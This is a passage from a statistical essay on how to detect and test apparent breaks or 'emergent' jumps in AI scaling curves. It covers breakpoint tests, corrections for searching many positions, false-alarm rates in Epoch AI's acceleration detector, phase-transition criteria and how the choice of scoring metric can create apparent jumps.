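| Eight-model example | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Eight models climbing evenly from 25 to 85 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Eight-model example plus two smaller models at 25 and 26 | 6.1 | 60 |
| GPT-3 on three-digit addition | 2.9 | 321 |

The eight-model curve has an obvious corner, but its breakthroughness is lower than that of an even climb over the same range. Four of its seven steps are large, so the median step is also large. Adding two smaller models that are also guessing makes most of the steps small and raises the score from 4.3 to 60, although the capability follows the same path. Breakthroughness is therefore higher for curves that are flat across most of the models tested, and an analyst can raise it by adding weak models.

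Like the slope ratio, this score can be inflated by a very small denominator. The median step in GPT-3's addition scores is 0.25 percentage points, or five problems out of 2,000. At an accuracy of 0.5%, the difference between two equally good models has a standard error of about 0.22 points from the choice of problems alone. The score of 321 therefore comes from dividing a large range by a step about as large as the noise. If more than half the steps were exactly zero, the score would be infinite. Neither formula accounts for how far apart the models are in size.

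BIG-bench applied the measure to real tasks, and Berti and colleagues mention figure-of-speech detection and identifying chemical elements among the tasks that scored high. But the ranking can depend on chance in training. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to count, using many seeds at each size. From runs with the same data and training settings, they could pick out one set with a smooth trend and another with a sudden breakthrough.

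### Rules for dating a break

Other rules say where a change happened without classifying the whole curve. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the sharpest angle. They studied BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, and wanted to know when during training it acquired grammatical structure. For a measure *f* and a chosen distance Δ, they take the time *t* that maximizes

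$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

This is the gain just after *t* minus the gain just before it. In the eight-model example, with Δ set to one tenfold increase, the value at *x* = 3 is 14 − 1 = 13, and no other point exceeds 2. The rule agrees with the fitted corner and doesn't divide by a small slope. If the measure falls as the model improves, as loss does, the analyst has to reverse its sign first, or the rule will pick the end of the drop instead of the beginning.

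The choice of Δ is a compromise. At a corner, the formula gives the change of slope multiplied by Δ, so halving Δ halves the signal but leaves the noise unchanged. If each score has an independent error of 1.4 points, the result has an error of about 3.4 points for any Δ. A small Δ can therefore pick out a random wobble, while a large one blurs together changes that happened at different times. The rule always returns a point, even when the curve has no break.

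A simpler method is to record when a score first crosses a threshold. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a capability counts as having emerged when the model's most likely next token is the correct one. The researchers could test only saved checkpoints, so they dated emergence to the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passed and the one before it. They assumed that once a model got the answer right, it would keep getting it right. This held for their tasks, but it doesn't hold everywhere. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the induction score of a 70-million-parameter model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

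The date at which a curve crosses a threshold depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In the eight-model example, the first model above 30% used 10^22 FLOP, the first above 50% used 10^23 and the first above 80% used 10^25, while the fitted corner is near 10^21 FLOP. A straight rising line would also cross all three thresholds, so a crossing date doesn't show how sharp the rise was.

The position and steepness of a rise can vary separately, so a single number for emergence can hide differences between curves. Aoyama and colleagues found this for induction heads under different training conditions. When each update used a smaller batch of text, the heads formed after more updates, but the slope of the rise showed no clear trend. When fewer of the training passages contained repeated word pairs, the rise became flatter without clearly shifting.

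### A verdict from three model sizes

A study of emotional support by chatbots shows how easily researchers can choose a label that the data don't fully support. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had AI judges score 49 models on conversations with simulated distressed users. Before scoring, they predicted that the models' ability to match a user's emotional tone would improve gradually with size, and said a breakpoint would count against this. Afterwards they declared the prediction "definitively falsified" in all four model families they examined.

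Their main evidence was the gap between neighbouring models, measured by Cliff's delta. This is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the larger model is higher than one from the smaller, minus the probability of the reverse. The largest gaps ranged from 0.53 to 0.91, above the study's threshold of 0.5 for emergence. But Cliff's delta measures how little two sets of scores overlap, and it can be large without any change of slope. If scores are normally distributed and each model improves on the last by one standard deviation, delta is about 0.52 at every step, even though the trend is a straight line.

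For commercial families, the steps run between product tiers such as Haiku and Sonnet, whose sizes are not public, so their slopes can't be calculated or compared. The effect sizes are also inconsistent. In one passage, Huang and colleagues report gaps of at least 0.5 in all four families, but their examples include 0.37 for OpenAI's models and 0.05 for Anthropic's.

The study fits a line to one family with known sizes, Qwen3.5, at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On logarithmic axes, the line explained 76% to 86% of the variation in most of the behaviours scored, and Huang and colleagues took the unexplained variation as a sign of emergence-like jumps. But a line can fit any two points exactly, so three points leave only one to test it. A mediocre fit also doesn't show which way a curve bends. At these sizes, scores of 6, 7.7 and 8 out of 10 would be levelling off, yet a line would explain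 78% of their variation. The researchers acknowledge that a broken scaling law needs at least five sizes and promise to test more. Until then, the right label is unresolved, because the data don't establish either jumps or gradual improvement.

### What a phase transition would require

Chen and colleagues say they use "phase transition" interchangeably with "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence", and Aoyama and colleagues do much the same. The term has a stronger meaning in physics.

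*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) sets out three requirements for a phase transition. The system must have a control parameter that someone can vary, such as temperature or the amount of training data. It must also have an order parameter, a quantity that describes its collective state and distinguishes one phase from the other, such as the overall magnetization of a magnet. Finally, a true transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, because the measured quantities normally change smoothly in a finite one.

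A system with two competing states shows why size matters. Let Δ now be the advantage of the new state over the old, which grows as the control parameter increases, and let Λ be a number that grows with the size of the system. Leaving out smaller corrections, the probability of finding the system in the new state is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Lambda\Delta}}$$

At any one size, this is an ordinary sigmoid, like those analysts fit to benchmark scores. It rises from 10% to 90% as Δ increases by about 4.4/Λ, which is 0.44 units when Λ is 10 and 0.0044 when Λ is 1,000. As Λ goes to infinity, the curve becomes a step. This narrowing from one size to the next identifies the transition, and a single curve cannot show it, however steep the curve is.

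The usual plot of benchmark scores against model size therefore lacks a second variable. Model size is already the control parameter, so the analyst would need another variable for the size of the system and a separate curve for each of its values.

This narrowing also distinguishes a transition from a crossover, which is rapid but stays smooth at every size. *Phase Transitions in Attention* gives a theory of both for simplified models learning to copy an earlier token, with the number of training examples as the control parameter. With softmax attention, the kind in standard language models, the preferred solution jumps straight to copying. With simpler linear attention, the model first starts to average over the whole context in a true but continuous transition, then shifts towards copying through a crossover. Both routes can produce a visible drop in loss, so an analyst couldn't tell from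 a steep segment alone which had occurred.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the physicists' test to a real network. Grokking is when a model memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The task was addition on a clock face with *p* hours, where *p* is prime. The control parameter was the fraction of all possible sums included in training, and the system size was *p*, with the network kept the same. Bi and colleagues argue that parameter count is unsuitable as the size variable because changing it produces a different class of model. They also reject accuracy as an order parameter because it measures the model's output, not how its internal representations are organized. Instead, they used the logarithm of the ratio between the variation in the network's internal activity along its five main directions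 and the variation along all the others.

They trained 50 seeds for each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions. As *p* increased, the change in the order parameter became steeper and narrower. They then calculated a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard tool for locating transitions:

$$U = 1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

Here *m* is the order parameter and the angle brackets are averages over seeds. *U* equals two-thirds if every run gives the same value and falls as the runs diverge. At a transition, the curves of *U* for different sizes should cross at a common point, and these crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. The peak in the differences between seeds also grew with *p*. A power law, which grows without limit, fit those peaks better than the levelling-off curve that a crossover would predict.

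A second experiment with larger primes strengthened the case against a crossover, although the estimated crossing moved to 0.418. The evidence is limited because the largest prime was 397, the researchers compared the power law with just one levelling-off curve, and they could not determine whether the transition was continuous or a jump. But the claim of a phase transition could have failed at several steps of their procedure, whereas calling a steep benchmark curve a phase transition involves no such test. Berti and colleagues report that most of the 137 emergent abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not yet been tested for an internal mechanism.

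### Does the test saturate, or the model?

A fitted plateau looks the same whether scores are near the test's maximum or the models have stopped improving. Suppose each model's ability is one unit higher than the last, and scores follow a standard sigmoid from 0% to 100%. Starting at 50%, five successive models would score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though ability keeps rising at the same rate.

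If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%. A model that has stopped improving and still can't solve 5% of the problems will get about the same score on a test with no errors. GPT-3's plateau at about 89% on the ReCoRD reading test is ambiguous in the same way.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports signs that scores level off both because tests have a ceiling and because gains in ability slow down. On 20 benchmarks, the strongest models' scores bunched together near the top. The researchers therefore also estimated 18 separate abilities on scales without that upper limit, and these still distinguished between the largest models. But the gains in ability also tapered off beyond a certain model size.

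One measure can also level off while the model keeps learning. In Chen and colleagues' BERT runs, the score for attending to grammatically related words spiked and then flattened, but the loss kept falling steeply, and accuracy on difficult grammatical examples began to rise sharply only afterwards.

An analyst can investigate a plateau by adding harder questions and by checking whthe remaining errors are really errors. If larger models score higher on the harder questions, the original test was saturated. A curve that is flat from the start can also be saturated. Huang and colleagues predicted that small models would get much better at handling users in danger as they grew, but found little change with size. Leading models averaged 9.6 out of 10, which left almost no room on the scale to detect further improvement. The researchers concluded that safety training had already brought even the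 smallest models close to the maximum.

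## How often do these methods find a break that is not there?

Suppose eight models, each using ten times as much computation as the last, improve in a straight line from 30% to 65%. Each takes a test of about 1,000 questions, so chance moves a score by about 1.5 points. They score 32, 34, 39, 43, 50, 54, 61 and 67. The best-fitting breakpoint is at the fourth model, where the slope appears to rise from 3.9 to 6.0 points per tenfold increase in computation.

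Adding a corner at the fourth model cuts the squared error from 15.1 to 3.9 and the BIC from 9.3 to 2.6, even though nothing happened there. That drop in BIC is enough to pass the six-point condition in the illustrative rule above. The curve still counts as gradual under that rule only because its slopes differ by less than a factor of four.

### Why the ordinary test fails

The usual way to test for a corner at a known position *c* is to compare the squared error of the straight line, SSE₀, with that of the broken line, SSE₁:

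$$F(c) = \frac{\mathrm{SSE}_0 - \mathrm{SSE}_1(c)}{\mathrm{SSE}_1(c)/(n-3)}$$

The numerator is the improvement in fit from letting the slope change. The denominator estimates the noise, and *n* − 3 is the number of spare data points when *c* is fixed. A related test, published by Gregory Chow in 1960, compares one line with two unjoined ones. *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization* (2024) describes it for a split at a preset position.

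In the example, the six candidate positions give these values.

| Candidate *c* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* | 12.1 | 13.3 | 14.5 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 1.7 |

If there were no break, *F* at a position chosen beforehand would exceed 6.6 in 5% of cases and would be 14.5 or more in 1.3%, so a value of 14.5 has a p-value of 0.013. But the analyst chose *c* = 3 because it had the largest *F*, so 0.013 is too small.

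Running six tests instead of one is only part of the problem. Standard theory also assumes that the breakpoint *c* has a true value, which the estimate approaches as the analyst adds models. If the slope doesn't change, *c* has no true value, because the term containing it disappears from the model and every value of *c* describes the same straight line. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) shows how this affects a test for a change in the average level. When there is no change, the test statistic at any fixed position follows the standard chi-squared distribution, but the largest value over all positions does not, even with unlimited data.

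The six tests overlap heavily, because moving the breakpoint by one model barely changes the fit. If they were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold by chance 26% of the time. With the overlap, the false positive rate for this design is at most 20%, or up to four times the nominal 5%.

### Three ways to allow for the search

The statistician Robert Davies worked on this problem in papers published in 1977 and 1987, and Muggeo's *segmented* package includes a test based on his approach. The analyst calculates a standardized slope change, *z*, at each candidate position. *M* is the largest of these, ignoring signs, and *V* is the total distance that *z* moves up and down from one candidate to the next. The approximate p-value is

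$$p \approx 2\,\Phi(-M) + \frac{2V e^{-M^2/2}}{\sqrt{8\pi}}$$

The first term, Φ(−*M*), is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −*M*, which is the ordinary p-value. The second term increases the p-value to account for searching. It grows with *V* because a statistic that varies more has more chances to exceed the threshold.

If the noise is known to be 1.5 points, the example's values of *z* are 2.18, 2.21, 2.24, 1.88, 1.85 and 1.31, so *M* is 2.24 and *V* is 0.98. The correction adds 0.032 to the ordinary p-value of 0.025. The corrected p-value is 0.057, so the corner is no longer significant at the 5% level.

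A second approach is to keep the largest *F*, known as sup-F, and compare it with a higher threshold. For the eight-model design, a threshold of about 17 keeps the false positive rate below 5%, and the observed 14.5 falls short. With plenty of data, there is also a general formula. *Efficient two-sample instrumental variable estimators with change points and near-weak identification* (2024) gives it for a close relative, the sup-Wald test. If there is no break, the largest statistic behaves like

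$$\sup_{\lambda}\; \frac{\lVert B(\lambda) - \lambda B(1)\rVert^2}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}$$

Here λ is the fraction of the data before the candidate break, and *B* is a set of random paths, one for each coefficient that may change. Subtracting λ*B*(1) makes every path start and end at zero.

The denominator approaches zero at the ends of the data, so the largest value would grow without limit if the search included them. *A Smoothed P-Value Test When There is a Nuisance Parameter* (2015) gives this as a reason to exclude candidate breaks near the ends. Analysts commonly exclude the first and last 15% of the data from the search. With that exclusion, the 5% threshold for a change in one coefficient is about 8.7, compared with 3.84 for a position fixed in advance.

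These standard thresholds don't suit scaling curves, because they assume large samples and explanatory variables without a trend. On a scaling curve, the explanatory variable is scale itself, which rises steadily from the first point to the last. The safer remedy is to simulate the search, using a bootstrap from the no-break line:

1. Fit the straight line, record its residuals (the differences between observed and predicted scores), and note the largest *F*.
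2. Build an artificial dataset by adding noise to the fitted line, for example by giving each residual a random sign.
3. Repeat the entire search on the artificial data and record its largest *F*.
4. Do this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose largest *F* is at least as big as the real one.

Step 3 is essential because testing only the original position would not account for the search for a break. Eight residuals have only 256 sign patterns, and reversing every sign gives the same *F*, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/128. When the noise comes mainly from the choice of questions, the analyst can instead simulate the number of correct answers for each model.

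Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz also recommend simulation, which they say is often the simplest option. In their tests, the thresholds from a large-sample formula were roughly twice as high as necessary, and a threshold that is too high hides real breaks. *Change-point detection in regression models for ordered data via the max-EM algorithm* (Diabaté, Nuel and Bouaziz, 2024) offers a faster approximation that requires fitting only the no-break model. In the paper's simulations, the approximation rejected a true no-break model at about the intended rate.

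### Errors from AIC and BIC

Many analysts choose the number of breaks with an information criterion instead of a significance test. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) normally adds a penalty of two for each fitted parameter, whereas BIC adds ln *n*. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, derived the AIC penalty for a break's position. It is the usual two for a kink but six for a jump, because a freely placed jump can fit random fluctuations much more closely.

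They then simulated 1,000 datasets for each of several curves. One curve was a staircase observed at 200 points, with two upward jumps, each 1.2 times the standard deviation of the noise.

| Criterion | No break | One | Two (correct) | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive AIC, two points per jump position | 1.6% | 4.2% | 35.8% | 58.4% |
| Corrected AIC, six points | 18.7% | 18.6% | 49.6% | 13.1% |
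| BIC | 83.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 0% |

Naive AIC found too many jumps in most datasets, while BIC usually found none, partly because a rising straight line fits a staircase fairly well. When the jumps were 50% larger, BIC found both jumps 62% of the time, but naive AIC still found too many in 65% of datasets.

For kinks, the problem was mostly missed breaks. One simulated curve was flat for the first half of the axis and then rose by two noise standard deviations. With 100 points, BIC missed the kink in 49% of datasets and AIC in 12%, although AIC added unnecessary kinks in another 10%. With 300 points, BIC was right 95% of the time and AIC 83%. The "naive" AIC for kinks used the heavier six-point penalty, so Nakajima and Ninomiya's results don't show that naive AIC finds too many breaks in general.

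All of these curves had at least one real break, so the simulations do not give a false positive rate for a straight line. They also used far more points than most scaling studies have, and BIC gives little protection against false breaks in small samples. With eight evenly spaced models and six candidate corners, BIC will choose a corner between 12% and 41% of the time when the true trend is a straight line. Requiring BIC to improve by at least six points reduces that to 8% or less.

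### Epoch AI's false alarms

The most direct evidence about false breaks in AI progress comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the group's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability scale. To test whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration, Ho, Denain and colleagues created artificial histories in which they knew whether one had occurred.

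In each history, the models' underlying capability rose at a constant rate until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose faster. The initial rate was based on the real one, about 0.55 units a year. Benchmark difficulty rose at a steady rate. A typical history had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and an S-shaped curve converted the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty into a score. The researchers added random noise and kept only scores within set limits, such as 5% to 95%.

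They then ran their detection method on the scores alone. It estimated each model's capability, concentrated on frontier models, and fitted two connected lines with a free breakpoint. If the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold, it reported an acceleration. They varied the size of the acceleration (two, four or eight times), the noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that accelerated (25% or all).

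At the baseline noise level, the method detected a doubled rate of progress within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time the most. On average, detection took 4.1 times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

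Ho and colleagues also generated histories with no acceleration. The method falsely detected one in 38% of them on average, with rates between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They call these rates relatively high and conclude that the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations to investigate, but that analysts should combine it with other evidence. They also describe the method as fairly ad hoc and suggest that established methods for time series or repeated testing might do better.

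Their caution is justified. At 60 models a year, three months provide about 15 models, only some of them at the frontier, and a slope fitted to so few points can easily look steep by chance. A threshold on the slope ratio doesn't account for that uncertainty, so the sensitivity that catches a real acceleration early also produces false alarms.

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. If that chance was 10% and the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise it to only 23% at the average false positive rate. It would rise to 44% at the lowest rate and 17% at the highest.

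### A smooth curve can pass a break test

If progress speeds up gradually, a breakpoint test can correctly reject a straight line but wrongly suggest that something happened on a particular date.

A simple example shows how this works. Let *u* run from 0 at the start of the observations to 1 at the end, and let capability follow *u*², which accelerates constantly and has no break anywhere. If the points are dense and evenly spaced, adding a corner at *c* removes this fraction of the straight line's squared error:

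$$\frac{15}{4}\,c\,(1-c)$$

The best corner is at the midpoint, *c* = 1/2, and it removes 94% of the error. The fitted slope is 0.5 before the corner and 1.5 after it, so the rate of progress seems to triple. As the analyst adds more points, the improvement per point stays just as large relative to the noise, so the evidence for a "break" eventually becomes overwhelming.

The date of this break depends entirely on the period observed. With data from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026, it falls at the start of 2023. Two more years of data from the same curve would move it to the start of 2024.

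Climate scientists have the same difficulty. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves a general version of the result. If a trend rises continuously at a faster-than-linear rate, a break test will, given enough data, reject the no-break model and locate a break. The paper therefore tests for curvature directly, using models such as

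$$x_t = \alpha + \lambda t + \beta\, t\log t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *x* is temperature, *t* is time and ε is noise. If β is zero, warming proceeds at a constant rate. If β is positive, warming speeds up, but by less and less over time, because the second derivative of *t* log *t* is 1/*t*. A second model uses *t*², and a third estimates the shape of the curve from the data.

After allowing for El Niño and solar activity, the *t* log *t* and *t*² models both found significant acceleration from 1970 to 2025 in all five major temperature records. Because monthly temperature errors persist from one month to the next, a *z*-like statistic had to exceed 2.5 or 2.6, rather than the usual 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. To find when the acceleration first became detectable, Vera-Valdés repeated the test on 432 overlapping periods, using a bootstrap to correct for the repeated testing. With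 the *t* log *t* model, this test first detected acceleration between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in three records and had not yet detected it in the other two.

Those are the dates when the evidence became strong enough, not when warming began to accelerate. Similarly, a test may need months or years of data to detect a gradual change in an AI trend. Curvature tests also depend on the analyst's choices. The *t* log *t* result depends on where time starts, and moving the starting year between 1955 and 1980 changed which records showed significant acceleration.

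### How the data can create a break

Even a correctly calibrated test can mislead if the plotted models differ from what it assumes.

With few models, a real break is hard to detect, and any break that reaches significance probably looks too large. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a jump of half a noise standard deviation in 100 observations, which their test had about a 50% chance of detecting. The estimated jump was 62% too large on average. With 400 observations, it was 7.4% too large. They also found that false breaks cluster near the ends of the data, where one or two unusual points can determine a segment. On a capability curve, the newest and largest models are at one of those ends.

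**Uneven noise.** The standard error of a score *p* on *N* independent questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). On a 1,000-question test, that is 0.3 percentage points for a model scoring 1% and 1.6 for one scoring 50%. An ordinary *F*-test assumes equal noise at every score. If most models are near the floor, the test underestimates the noise among the few that score higher, so random variation in their scores can look like a change of slope. The same problem arises when most models are near the ceiling and a few are below it. Checkpoints from a single training run have a different problem, because neighbouring checkpoints may share a temporary dip or spike.

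**Choice of axis.** A trend that is straight when plotted against computation can bend when plotted against parameters. If a developer first makes models larger without adding training data, then increases both in proportion, the slope on a parameter axis doubles. The vertical axis can also create a bend, particularly if only completely correct answers earn credit.

**Small test sets.** At scores around 50%, a 200-question test has a standard error of 3.5 points. With eight evenly spaced models and a corner near the middle, the measured slope would have to change by about 5.4 points per tenfold increase to be significant after a search. The required change falls to 2.4 points with 1,000 questions and 0.8 with 10,000. These figures cover only the sampling of questions, and adding questions does not reduce differences between training runs.

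Studies of progress over time often keep only the models that beat all earlier ones. The best of many attempts tends to benefit from luck, and the best result tends to improve with more attempts. If abilities are normally distributed, the best of 10 models will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A rapid increase in the number of releases could therefore make the records rise faster for a while, even if the typical model kept improving at the same rate.

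The starting date also affects the results of these studies. Epoch has only a handful of models from before 2023, and when Ho and colleagues included them, their estimate of a real acceleration in 2024 fell from 1.95 times to about 1.7 times.

### Training on the test task

Pooling models from different developers creates another risk, because a difference in training methods can look like an effect of scale. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied one such difference in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles benchmark questions, or choose training data according to how it affects benchmark scores. This gives some models much more practice than others, though it isn't cheating, since the training data needn't include the test questions themselves.

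The researchers tested 56 base models, meaning models without later instruction or chat training, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, the multiple-choice exam described earlier, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps. To each benchmark they fitted a flat floor and a corner, with an extra term for newer models:

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

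*A* is accuracy, *C* is training computation, *c*ₑ is the breakpoint and *r* is the chance level. *N* is one for models trained after November 2023 and zero for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' advantage at equal computation. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. If most of the larger models happened to be new and an analyst left out the θ term, this advantage could look like a break caused by scale.

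The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and some rose from chance to well above it. The remaining gap between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

A second experiment came closer to testing the cause. The researchers used only older models and gave some of them the extra practice, which reproduced the kind of advantage that newer models had shown. The advantage disappeared when they trained both groups on the same material. They also reworded the questions in two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, to match MMLU's multiple-choice format. Newer models had shown no apparent advantage on these benchmarks before the change, but they did afterward. Practice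 with the format would explain that pattern, which memorized test answers would not.

The extra practice also changed the apparent emergence. As models received more of it, their scores began to rise at much smaller scales and increased more linearly with the logarithm of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that this happened even on MMLU, where changing the scoring method had not removed the emergence.

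This is strong evidence that a breakpoint on these benchmarks depends on how models were prepared as well as how large they are. But the small models may have learned mathematics, and not just the format, from the hundreds of thousands of examples, so the adjusted curve measures what a model can do after that training. A developer worried about how an unmodified model will behave still needs the original curve. The adjustment also requires access to the models' weights and enough suitable training data, which may not exist for a new or unusual task.

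### Checks before reporting a break

| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Searching for the position | Simulate data from the no-break line and repeat the whole search |
| Smooth curvature | Compare the corner with a quadratic or similar curve; lengthen and shorten the period to see whether the break moves with it |
| Few models | Refit the curve without each model in turn; require at least three models on each side |
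| Uneven noise | Give precise scores more weight, and use each score's own error in the simulations |
| Related checkpoints | Train several seeds; change the signs of neighbouring residuals together in the bootstrap |
| Choice of axis | Repeat the fit with parameters, computation and a different score |
| Small test set | Calculate the smallest detectable change of slope before fitting |
| Mixed model families | Fit each family separately, or give each its own starting level; where possible, give all models the same practice |
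| Record-setters only | Apply the same selection to the simulated data, and also fit the trend for all models |

An analyst with enough models can also avoid the search problem by finding the breakpoint in one set of models and testing that exact position in another. The ordinary *F*-test is then valid, provided the noise meets its assumptions, because the second set was not used to choose the position. Both sets need the same axis and scoring rule. Models of the same family trained with new seeds provide the cleanest test, because a different family might have a real break somewhere else.

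## Does the jump disappear when the scoring changes?

Under exact-match scoring, a language model gets no credit unless every token in its answer is right, so a model that gets nine tokens in ten right can score no better than one that gets them all wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such scoring had produced many of the reported emergent abilities. In their account, the models improve steadily and the choice of score makes the improvement look sudden.

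Their derivation starts with the per-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Suppose this falls as a power law in the number of parameters, *N*, with *c* and α as positive constants:

$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Undoing the logarithm gives the probability *p* that one token is right. An answer of *L* tokens is right only if all of them are, so if the tokens are independent, their probabilities multiply:

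$$p = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\alpha}\right], \qquad \text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = \exp\!\left[-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\alpha}\right]$$

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that tokens are not independent. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, get the same formula without assuming independence by defining *p* as the chance that each token is right given that all the earlier ones were.

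Token edit distance is a less strict alternative that counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. Its average is about *L*(1 − *p*), so it changes in proportion to the per-token error rate.

### The same outputs, scored twice

Suppose we test eight models on questions with ten-token answers, and each model was trained with ten times as much computation as the last. Their per-token accuracy rises evenly from 30% to 93%.

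| Model | Tokens correct | Average wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7.0 | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 39% | 6.1 | 0.008% |
| 3 | 48% | 5.2 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 57% | 4.3 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 66% | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 75% | 2.5 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 84% | 1.6 | 17.5% |
| 8 | 93% | 0.7 | 48.4% |

Per-token accuracy follows a straight line, so adding a kink can't improve the fit. For exact match, a kink at the sixth model cuts the squared error from 833 to 62, and the slope rises from 0.5 to 21.6 points per tenfold increase in computation. The *F* statistic is 63, far above the threshold of about 17, which accounts for searching for the kink's location. A break test would therefore detect a kink in exact match but not in per-token accuracy, although both metrics score the same answers.

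The kink appears because a gain in per-token accuracy raises exact match much more when per-token accuracy is already high. The slope of *p*^*L* is *Lp*^(*L*−1). With ten tokens, one extra percentage point of per-token accuracy adds 0.02 points to exact match when per-token accuracy is 50%, but 3.9 points when it is 90%.

A small test set makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. On 1,000 questions, the three smallest models would average 0.006, 0.08 and 0.6 correct answers, and there is about an even chance that all three would score zero. An analyst might then conclude that they had no ability.

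The example assumes even gains in accuracy, but the power law gives slightly different results. In the formula, *L* multiplies the loss, so a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. If α is 0.5, a ten-token answer needs 100 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, find the same kind of delay when a test requires *k* parts of an answer to be right at once. The scale at which they can guarantee that the score will pass a given threshold is *k*^(1/α) times larger.

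The steepness depends only on α. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 1.34/α tenfold increases in parameters, or about 4.5 if α is 0.3. A long answer can explain why a rise comes late, but the rise is also steep only if the loss on that task falls quickly. In the table, the loss falls faster and faster, by 22% between the first two models and 58% between the last two. The slides of the ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), from a Stanford discussion of the paper, use an exponent of 10 to draw a nearly vertical curve.

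### Arithmetic with partial credit

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump when the answers had four or five digits. They reported smooth improvement when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance.

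They then generated more test questions to measure low accuracies more precisely. Every model beat chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that small models sometimes appeared unable to do a task only because the test had too few questions to detect their low accuracy.

The evidence for smoothness is weaker. Four models are too few to test for a corner, because fitting one takes four parameters, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next. Berti and colleagues also point out that several edit-distance curves are irregular, and that the paper claims a qualitative match to its mathematical model without error bounds or a statistical test.

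They object to the second set of plots too, because these put accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a large jump from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. In the table above, the first step would look largest on such an axis because exact match grows 14-fold, although it adds less than 0.01 percentage points. The last step would look smallest, at 2.8-fold, although it adds 31 points. A logarithmic axis is useful for checking whether small models score above zero, but it doesn't remove the jump that a user would notice.

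They object to edit distance itself because it measures similarity between strings rather than skill at arithmetic. In their example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is only one edit away from the correct answer although it is wrong by 7,000. This objection is only partly convincing, since three correct digits are still evidence that the model is doing something right. But some digits are easier to get right than others. When two four-digit numbers have a five-digit sum, its first digit is always 1, so a model can earn a fifth of the credit by learning that pattern without doing any addition.

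Partial credit can also hide a real jump. Suppose four digits of a five-digit answer improve gradually, while accuracy on the remaining digit jumps from 10% to 95% because the model has learned to carry. The average number of wrong digits would fall by only 0.85 at the jump, which might be hard to see among the gradual gains. The pretraining loss can hide sudden changes in a similar way, because it averages over all text.

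### Which BIG-bench scores show emergence?

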